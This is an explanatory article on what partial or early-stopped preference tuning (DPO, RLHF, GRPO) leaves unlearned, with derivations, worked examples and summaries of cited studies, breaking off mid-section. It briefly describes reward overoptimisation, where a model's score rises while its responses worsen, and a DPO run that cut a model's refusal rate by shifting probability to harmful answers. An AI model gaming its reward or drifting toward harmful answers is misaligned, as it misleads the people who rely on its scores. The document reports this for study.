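# What partial or early-stopped preference tuning leaves unlearned in language models

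## Preference tuning and the ways a run can be cut short

Preference tuning is a late stage of training a language model. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and adjust the model's parameters until it favours responses of the better kind. The stage is short, often a single pass over the data, and developers usually save several checkpoints (copies of the model at particular steps) and keep one. An earlier checkpoint costs less to train, but even if it scores about the same as a later one from the same run on a standard benchmark, it might lack something the later one learned.

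A preference-tuning run that is cut short may leave nothing unlearned. But the model may have learned only the broad lessons of the comparisons, such as answering the question politely and in some detail, and missed the finer ones, such as which of two polite and competent answers treats the people concerned more fairly. Whether that happens depends on what the training optimises, how the run was cut short, and what counts as a fine distinction, an idea researchers use in more than one way.

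### From example responses to preference pairs

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer by raising the probability it gives to example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for the stages after SFT with InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives each response to a prompt a single score. Finally, the team used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, to tune the SFT model to score well on about 31,000 prompts. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers preferred the outputs of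 a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

A ranking breaks down into preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To get from pairs to scores, researchers mostly assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

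$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore has no way to represent a preference that is slight but unanimous: if every labeller picks the same response, the fitted reward difference is large, however little separates the two texts.

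RLHF then looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own responses, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and beta controls how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. Optimising beyond that region leads to overoptimisation, in which the score rises while the responses get worse.

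This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It follows that the odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is their difference in reward. At a beta of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148, while a difference of 0.05 multiplies them by only 1.6. So even a run that reaches its optimum expresses small differences in reward weakly, and some of what looks like unfinished learning belongs to the objective.

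Rafailov and colleagues then solved the formula for the reward. The constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

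Here $g(y)$ is how much log-probability a response has gained over the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models tuned with DPO or a variant. He judges that reinforcement learning still performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, but developers and experimenters keep using DPO because it is much simpler to run.

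### One pair through the DPO loss

Before the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$ for every pair in the dataset. If beta is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −38 and lowered that of the rejected response from −42 to −45, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

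| Reward margin | Loss | Weight of the pair in the next update |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The last column gives the weight on each pair's contribution to the gradient, which is $\sigma$ of minus the margin. Pairs with a large positive margin therefore have little further effect on the model. Most of the remaining gradient comes from pairs whose margin is near or below zero, and stopping early loses the updates they would have produced.

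A positive margin shows only that the chosen response gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 20 units of log-probability and the chosen response gains 5, the model still favours the rejected one. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability, is therefore a separate measure. The margin can also be positive when the chosen response has become less likely. If its log-probability drops by 5 while the rejected one's drops by 10, the margin is again 0.5. Lambert describes this joint fall as a known weakness of DPO.

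### The two usual benchmarks

Much of the evidence on preference tuning comes from two tests in which a language model is the judge. One of them, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies a baseline response to each and also judges, and the win rate is the average probability with which it prefers the tested model's response. The judge tends to prefer longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) moved the baseline model's own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be concise or detailed. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% in the same test. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with that of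 Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths. A GPT-4 judge usually grades each response from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who designed the benchmark, warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between two answers.

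### Four ways to fall short

A truncated run ends before it has fully used its training signal. It may have too few steps, too few pairs, too few trainable parameters or too strong a constraint to stay close to the reference model. Strictly, only a run with too few steps is stopped early. Its data, objective and trainable parameters are unchanged, so the model could still learn what it missed if training resumed from the checkpoint.

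Researchers mostly choose the length of a preference-tuning run by custom. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained for one epoch, a single pass over the data, because earlier work had done so. A longer run can change how settings compare. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of beta. The run at 0.002 overtook the run at 0.01 in distance from the reference model only after the third epoch, so stopping both after one epoch would have given the opposite ranking.

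Training on too few preference pairs is a different problem from training for too few steps, and extra steps may not fix it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separated the two in a synthetic experiment, where a large "gold" reward model replaced human labellers and smaller reward models learned from its labels. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score, while making one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The result concerns reward models, so it applies to DPO only by analogy.

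In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DPO on 5,000 selected pairs performed about as well as DPO on the full 16,500, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the 5,000 were the pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality, and accuracy on test tasks is a poor measure of whatever the other 11,500 might have taught.

Developers short of memory often train only a few parameters. The common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Gao, Li and colleagues tested their own variant of DPO with both full training and LoRA. On Llama-3-8B the length-controlled win rate was 24.9% with full training and 21.1% with LoRA; on Mistral-7B the gap was smaller, 27.1% against 25.4%. Learning rates and batch sizes also differed, so the number of trained parameters may not explain the whole gap. In one set of experiments, Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the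 Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, trained only Llama-2-7B's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. However long it trains, a model tuned this way can only reweight the distinctions its frozen layers already make, not form new ones.

The remaining case, a strong tie to the reference model, is the easiest to confuse with early stopping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the KL penalty had an effect "akin to early stopping". The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty just made the score settle sooner. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to their settings. Unlike an early-stopped model, a model held close by a large penalty stays close if training continues. The penalty may also limit some kinds of learning more than others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct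 Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and its relatives, found that smaller models and models permitted less KL divergence relied more on simple features such as length.

In DPO beta does a second job, which blurs the line further. Lambert describes beta as fixing the KL distance, and for a run taken all the way to its optimum that is a fair description. Kruzhilov showed that in a finite run beta also scales the size of each update. At the first step the gradient with respect to the log-probability gap is exactly $\beta/2$ in size, so a very small beta, which ought to let the model roam, can leave it almost where it began. He modelled this with a stopping tolerance $\tau$, a gradient size below which a pair no longer has any practical effect. It lumps together optimiser noise, the decay of the learning rate and the finite length of the run. Training on a pair then ends at a log-probability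 gain of

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

When beta is below $2\tau$, the run makes almost no progress. As beta rises above that, the gain increases to a peak near $4.6\tau$ and then declines. In Kruzhilov's experiments $\tau$ was about 0.0006, and consistent with this pattern, the final KL divergence was larger at a beta of 0.002 (0.83 per token) than at 0.01 (0.54). He used plain gradient descent, and the adaptive optimisers common in practice partly mask the effect. Some of his runs had nearly identical loss curves but KL divergences that differed several-fold, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that a run has finished.

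### Three things that pass for subtle

A subtle preference can mean a small gap in judged quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures a pair's difficulty by subtracting the rejected response's rating from the chosen one's, and treats pairs with smaller gaps as harder. Small gaps are common in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs rated by language models, where roughly half the pairs differ by less than one point. Ratings are easy to use because they come with the data, but they may not be comparable across prompts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier method that ranked four responses per prompt and called best-against-worst pairs easy and best-against-second-best pairs hard. An "easy" pair on one prompt can be harder than a "hard" pair on another, so the paper orders pairs by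 their difficulty for the model being trained.

Im and Li took 500 statements that a given persona would endorse and 500 that it would not, and compared the model's average internal representations of the two groups. The groups were well separated for "agreeableness" but overlapped much more for "subscribes to total utilitarianism." This overlap is specific to one model's representations, and people might find the same statements easy to sort.

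Responses can differ in values in ways that barely show on the surface. Two answers about a polluting factory could be equally long and courteous, and give the same facts in the same order, while one treats harm to the people downstream as a reason to act and the other treats it only as a legal risk. A rater scoring helpfulness could well give them the same mark. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, come closest to measuring such differences with what they call the value gap. They use GPT-4o to classify whether a response supports, opposes or stays neutral on a topic such as immigration, and compare the results for chosen and rejected responses. In standard preference datasets, the two are nearly the same. Even this measure is coarse, since both factory answers might count as support for regulation.

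People often read evidence about one of these as evidence about another. Gao, Li and colleagues recorded the step after which a pair's reward margin stayed above 0.4, and found that mostly the same pairs were learned late across runs. They suggested that the late pairs involve "nuanced preference differences" beyond a small model's capacity. In their appendices, however, the gap in ratings, whether from GPT-4 or from a reward model, overlapped heavily between easy and difficult pairs. Moderately difficult pairs required skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Some of the most difficult pairs were mislabeled. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text, the rejected response is "Yes.", and the chosen response talks enthusiastically about passports without answering. Mislabeling cannot be the whole explanation, because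 flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not restore performance.

Pang and colleagues trained separate models on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels and found that models learned pairs with smaller rating gaps more slowly. The two findings are compatible because pairs with small gaps can be slower to learn on average even though the gap is a poor guide to when a model will learn any particular pair.

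## Why clear contrasts are learned before fine ones

A pair's rating gap may be a poor predictor of when a model will learn it. According to an early theory of DPO from Im and Li, a model learns quickly where its hidden states for the prompts already separate the cases, and slowly where they overlap. In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward gap matters directly, because responses with similar rewards produce a weak gradient.

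### DPO as a sorting problem

Im and Li chose a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each prompt contains the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" and a statement from Anthropic's persona dataset. The chosen response is Yes if the statement fits the persona and No if it doesn't, and the rejected response is the other word. For "agreeableness", the chosen response is Yes for a statement about treating people with kindness and No for one about enjoying arguments.

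The model turns the prompt $x$ into a final hidden state $g(x)$, a vector of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B). Its last layer holds a row of weights $W[y]$ for each token $y$, and the token's score before normalisation, its logit, is $W[y]\cdot g(x)$. If training changes only this layer, the normalising constant cancels, and the reward margin of a statement whose right answer is Yes is

$$r(x) = \beta\,\big(\Delta W[\text{Yes}] - \Delta W[\text{No}]\big)\cdot g(x),$$

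where $\Delta W$ is the change since the start of training. For a statement whose right answer is No, the sign flips. DPO then amounts to finding a direction in the space of hidden states that separates the two classes of statement.

Im and Li call the distance between the two classes' mean hidden states, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the distinguishability of the behaviour. They write it as a power of the dimension $d$, $\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\| = d^{\Delta}$. With 4,096 dimensions, a distance of 4 corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 1/6, and a distance of 64 to 1/2.

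### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.1 limits how far the last layer can move. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, and with high probability,

$$\|W(t) - W(0)\| \le 6\beta'\eta\, t\, d^{\Delta - 1/2}, \qquad \beta' = \beta\sqrt{d}.$$

The limit works out to $6\beta\eta t$ times the distance between the class means, so halving the distance halves the limit. Because this is only an upper bound, it rules out fast movement for a behaviour whose classes nearly coincide, but it doesn't show that a behaviour with well-separated classes moves fast, or that the movement improves the answers.

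The guarantee of progress comes from Theorem 4.2, which needs the statements within each class to cluster tightly. Each class's covariance $\Sigma$ must satisfy $\|\Sigma\| \le c_v d^{1/2 - 2v}$, where a larger $v$ means a tighter cluster. The hidden states must also be no longer than a fixed multiple of the distance between the means. The model's boundary between Yes and No starts as the vector $W_B = W[\text{Yes}] - W[\text{No}]$. Let $\phi$ be the cosine of the angle between $W_B$ and $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which is close to the best direction for separating the classes. Under the theorem, $t$ steps raise this cosine by no less than

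$$\beta'\eta\, t\, d^{\Delta-1/2}\cdot\frac{1 - \phi - 13d^{-v}}{8\|W_B\| + 1/(24\beta' c'_n)},$$

with $c'_n$ a constant. The guaranteed improvement grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the distance between the means. It is small, though, because the theorem covers at most $d^{1/2-\Delta-v}/(72\beta'^2\eta c'_n)$ steps. With that many steps in the formula, a boundary that starts at a right angle to the mean difference, or closer to it, has a guaranteed gain in cosine of less than 0.01.

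Theorem 4.3 gives an accuracy guarantee based on the improved boundary. If at least $p\%$ of the statements fall on the correct side of the mean-difference boundary by a large enough margin, the model classifies at least $p\%$ correctly after the same number of steps, which is inversely proportional to the distance between the means. The theorem assumes that $\phi$ is not negative, so it doesn't cover a model that initially leans the wrong way, and in practice DPO often fails to reverse such rankings. The required margin is also at least as large as the proof's upper limit on the length of a hidden state, so hardly any real statement would qualify. The theorems are informative about how learning speed scales with distance, but the experiments are better evidence of how fast real models learn.

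### The first step and the priority level

Preference datasets mix many behaviours, and one update has to serve them all. For the first step Im and Li could work out exactly how each behaviour fares. Every pair starts with the same weight, ½. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two class means for behaviour $i$, calculated from its training statements. With $m$ behaviours of equal size, the first DPO update moves the Yes row along the average of these differences,

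$$\bar b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i,$$

and moves the No row the opposite way. The average gain in the right answer's logit for behaviour $i$ is proportional to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. Dividing by the length of $\bar b$ and of the longest mean difference, $b_*$, gives what Im and Li call the priority level:

$$P_i = \frac{\bar b\cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|}.$$

Suppose behaviour A has the mean difference (4, 0) and behaviour B has (0, 1). The average is (2, 0.5). Its product with A's difference is 8 and with B's is 0.5, so the first step helps A 16 times as much as B, although A's classes are only four times as far apart. The priority levels are 0.97 and 0.06. Tilting B's mean difference while keeping its length at about 1 changes the outcome:

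| Mean difference of B | Effect of first step on A | Effect of first step on B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.87), partly aligned with A | 9 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1), at a right angle to A | 8 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0.87), partly opposed to A | 7 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the first step makes B worse. B is as distinguishable as before, but A dominates the update, which points partly in the wrong direction for B.

The formula for $P_i$ covers one step, but a simplified model shows what could happen over later steps. Suppose every statement sits exactly at its class mean, the means lie symmetrically about zero, and A and B are at right angles. Each margin $r$ then grows at a rate $c\,\sigma(-r)$, with $c$ proportional to the squared distance between the means, which gives $r + e^{r} - 1 = ct$. When A's margin reaches 2 and its loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, B's margin is only about 0.25 and its loss 0.58.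 B needs 16 times as many steps as A to reach any given margin, but will reach it if training continues. In the opposed case, B's margin first dips below zero and starts to recover once A's has reached about 1, because A's pairs then carry much less weight. Stopping during the dip would leave the model slightly worse on B than the reference model.

### Tests on Llama-2 and Mistral

Im and Li tested the theory on five behaviours of increasing distinguishability. When they trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the weights moved roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For the more distinguishable behaviours, the weights moved faster and the loss fell faster. They then trained all the parameters for one epoch with AdamW at a beta of 0.01. The theory no longer strictly applies in this case because the hidden states change during training, but the model still learned the more distinguishable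 behaviours faster, on both training and test statements. The pattern held at betas of 0.001, 0.1 and 1, and on Mistral-7B.

The effect of priority level was tested by training on two behaviours at once. When the behaviours were "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that" and "risk seeking", which have a large gap in priority, the loss fell clearly faster for the higher-priority one. "Desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam", whose priority levels are close, followed similar loss curves. Both results held whether training updated only the last layer or the full model. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern on other pairs. For example, the losses for "has strong aesthetic preferences" and "desire to cooperate with different AIs to achieve its goals", which have a small priority gap, stayed very close for most of the run.

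A behaviour can be easy to distinguish even when the idea behind it is subtle, so a ranking by distinguishability doesn't order values from crude to refined. Of the five behaviours, "subscribes to Buddhism" was the easiest to distinguish, "desire to not have memory erased" was the second easiest, and "subscribes to average utilitarianism" was the hardest. For Mistral-7B, the highly distinguishable behaviours included "willingness to make acausal trades with other AIs to help humanity", although acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other without any contact, is an abstruse idea even among philosophers. Distinctive vocabulary may explain some of this, since a statement about the Buddha's teaching is easy to recognise without any grasp of its ethics.

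Full training also makes the two classes easier to distinguish. After DPO, they lay further apart and each was more tightly clustered. When Im and Li then flipped the labels and trained again, the DPO-tuned model learned the opposite preferences faster than the untuned one did. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, about 100 steps with flipped labels brought the average gap in log-probability between the two responses back near the untuned model's. A contrast that is fine at the start may therefore become clearer during training, so a calculation from the initial hidden states may overstate how long it takes to learn.

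These experiments differ from ordinary preference tuning most in their one-word answers. The responses in the persona task are always Yes and No, so all the difficulty lies in telling prompts apart. In ordinary preference data, the difference lies in the responses, which may run to hundreds of words.

### Later work on the DPO gradient

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, extended the analysis past the first step. It follows training only while the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value, as is common in short runs. With fixed hidden states and one-token answers, the margin of pair $j$ changes at a rate proportional to

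$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\,\big[(\mathbf{y}_{w,j}-\mathbf{y}_{l,j})\cdot(\mathbf{y}_{w,i}-\mathbf{y}_{l,i})\big]\,\big[g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and each $\mathbf{y}$ is a vector with a 1 at the position of its token and zeros elsewhere. The factor $\sigma(-r_i)$ is the weight that pair $i$ still has. The first bracket is 2 if the two pairs have the same right answer and −2 if they have opposite ones, and the second measures how similar their prompts look to the model. Every pair therefore pushes every other. A pair gains quickly if many similar prompts share its answer, and slowly if it has few neighbours or if its neighbours have the opposite answer.

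The number of examples also affects how soon a distinction is learned, regardless of how fine it is. Im and Li found that training reaches a given loss sooner when there are more examples per concept, such as a personality trait or a political view. A value that appears in only a handful of pairs could therefore be learned late even if it is clear to the model.

Preferences can also affect each other less directly than the dot product in the priority level suggests. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with DPO on one preference after another in four settings. The updates for different preferences were nearly at right angles, though the study measured them only in LoRA's added parameters. Earlier preferences still shifted, some for the worse and some for the better, and averages over the dataset hid large changes in individual pairs.

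Similarity between the two responses in a pair causes a different problem. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) also used the persona data, but varied the response words. In one example, a model was trained on a single prompt to prefer No to Never. The margin between No and Never improved, as DPO requires, but the probability of No often fell, and much of the lost probability went to Yes. In OLMo-1B, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs.

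A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The tokens Never, No and Yes sit at −1.5, −1 and 1 on a scale from denial to agreement. To favour No over Never, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of No minus Never, here by +0.5. Each token's logit changes by its position times that amount, so Never loses 0.75, No loses 0.5 and Yes gains 0.5. The loss falls because No's logit has risen relative to Never's, but Yes's logit has risen relative to both.

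For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the hidden states the model produces along each response. The pairs that score as most similar contribute most to the fall in the chosen response's probability. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this. DPO is slow to start learning a fine distinction between two similar responses, and more steps can also do damage.

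Two studies tracked the gradient through whole training runs. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split it into a part that makes the chosen response more likely and a part that makes the rejected one less likely. In Pythia-2.8B, trained on UltraFeedback, the first part was stronger early on, and the second gradually came to dominate. They also found that the weight on each pair mostly reduced the influence of pairs the model had already learned, and carried little useful information about reward. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the effect of a DPO step depends on how probable the two responses are to begin with. In its experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely. Early and late checkpoints may therefore differ in what the gradient was doing,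 as well as in how many pairs the model had learned.

### Reinforcement learning and similar rewards

DPO's labels record which response is better but not by how much. A pair with hidden rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 starts with the same weight as a pair with 0.51 and 0.49. In reinforcement learning, the reward enters the update, so these two pairs produce different updates from the start.

For each prompt, the model samples responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, to get each response's advantage, then raises or lowers the response's log-probability in proportion to that advantage. If two responses to one prompt score 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. If two responses to another prompt score 0.51 and 0.49, the advantages are +0.01 and −0.01. Other things being equal, the updates from the second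 prompt are 40 times smaller.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. If $V(x;\theta)$ is the model's expected reward on prompt $x$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's logits, and STD is the standard deviation of reward over the model's own responses. The gradient vanishes as that spread goes to zero, even if the average reward is far from its maximum. PPO behaves in the same way. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with similar rewards still contributes little beside the others.

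Experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base tested for this effect on seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward across responses. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering task, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering, so nearly all its responses scored badly. The correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs didn't help. Running SFT before reinforcement learning raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54, and 40% of the usual SFT steps on 1% of the examples were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with full SFT.

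Unlucky sampling could have explained these results, so the researchers also built small classification tasks where they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on examples with little initial spread in reward, while SFT succeeded quickly. In these extreme cases, the model gave the right answer almost no probability. The problem is milder when a model must learn a fine preference between two responses it already produces often.

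Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. This bound does not depend on accuracy, so training can be slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write.

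In the main experiment, a large reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgment. The team trained smaller reward models on its labels and made one artificial reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and tuned Pythia-2.8B against each reward model.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
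|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own responses. These figures are based on only six reward models, and the artificial one helps make the accuracy correlation negative. The average of variance and accuracy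 was the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

In a run of only an epoch or two, a reward model that separates responses widely can beat one that ranks them more accurately, and the advantage of accurate ranking appears only later in training. Reward variance also depends on the language model that writes the responses. Razin and colleagues proved that which of two reward models works better can change with the starting model, because each reward model may separate only responses that one of two starting models rarely writes.

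### How GRPO changes the scale

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes much of this difference between prompts. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates the advantage of response $i$, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes it, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

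For rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.4, and for 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.01. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. In larger groups, a tiny difference can still have the same effect as a large one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the example of eight responses, seven with equal rewards and one with a slightly higher reward. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the rest get −0.35, however small the difference in reward.

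The division magnifies errors in the reward by the same factor. Suppose the reward model's scores carry independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. For true rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the errors almost never change the order. For 0.51 and 0.49, they reverse it about 39% of the time, and GRPO then trains the model towards the worse response at full strength. On average the better response still gets an advantage of about 0.22, compared with 1 for the clear prompt. Without the division, it would get only one-fortieth of the clear prompt's advantage. So GRPO gives the fine distinction more weight but makes each update on it unreliable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Cutting the spread of rewards by a factor of 40, with the noise unchanged, raises that limit 1,600-fold. Sampling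 more responses lowers it only in proportion to their number.

Whether the division helps in practice depends on the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, as reward-model scores often are, but made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argues for the division because it acts like a separate learning rate for each prompt and can speed up convergence. In his experiments, it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model during the middle phase of training, when the spread of rewards varied most between prompts, but at 7 billion parameters the difference was too small to detect.

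GRPO also can't learn from a response that the model never samples. If the model gives the better kind of response 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will contain none. All eight rewards are then equal, so GRPO learns nothing from that group. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update is still proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards after GRPO divides by it. Without the division, the update would be proportional to the variance.

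GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the relative weight of a clear contrast and a fine one within the same group. Suppose that being well written adds 0.8 to a response's reward and treating people fairly adds 0.02. If four responses to a prompt have rewards of 0.91, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.09, their advantages after the division are about 1.02, 0.97, −0.97 and −1.02. Good writing still counts for 40 times as much as fairness. GRPO magnifies the difference in fairness to +1 and −1 only once the model has learned to write well and its responses score 0.91 or 0.89, so a run that stops before then teaches the model little about fairness.

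## The order in which preference pairs are learned in practice

Theory predicts that a model learns clear contrasts before fine ones, at least for one-word answers. Real preference data is messier, because two long responses can differ in accuracy, length, tone and values at once. In experiments on such data, different models still learn roughly the same pairs late. Researchers disagree about why models learn these pairs late and whether to train on them at all.

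### The learned step

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao and colleagues define a pair's learned step as the step after which its reward margin stays above 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0.4 means only a 60% probability that the chosen response is better. The team used a beta of 0.01 in its main training runs, so the chosen response has to gain 40 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one to reach that margin. They measured learned steps only on held-out pairs, because a training pair can look easy just by appearing early in the shuffled data.

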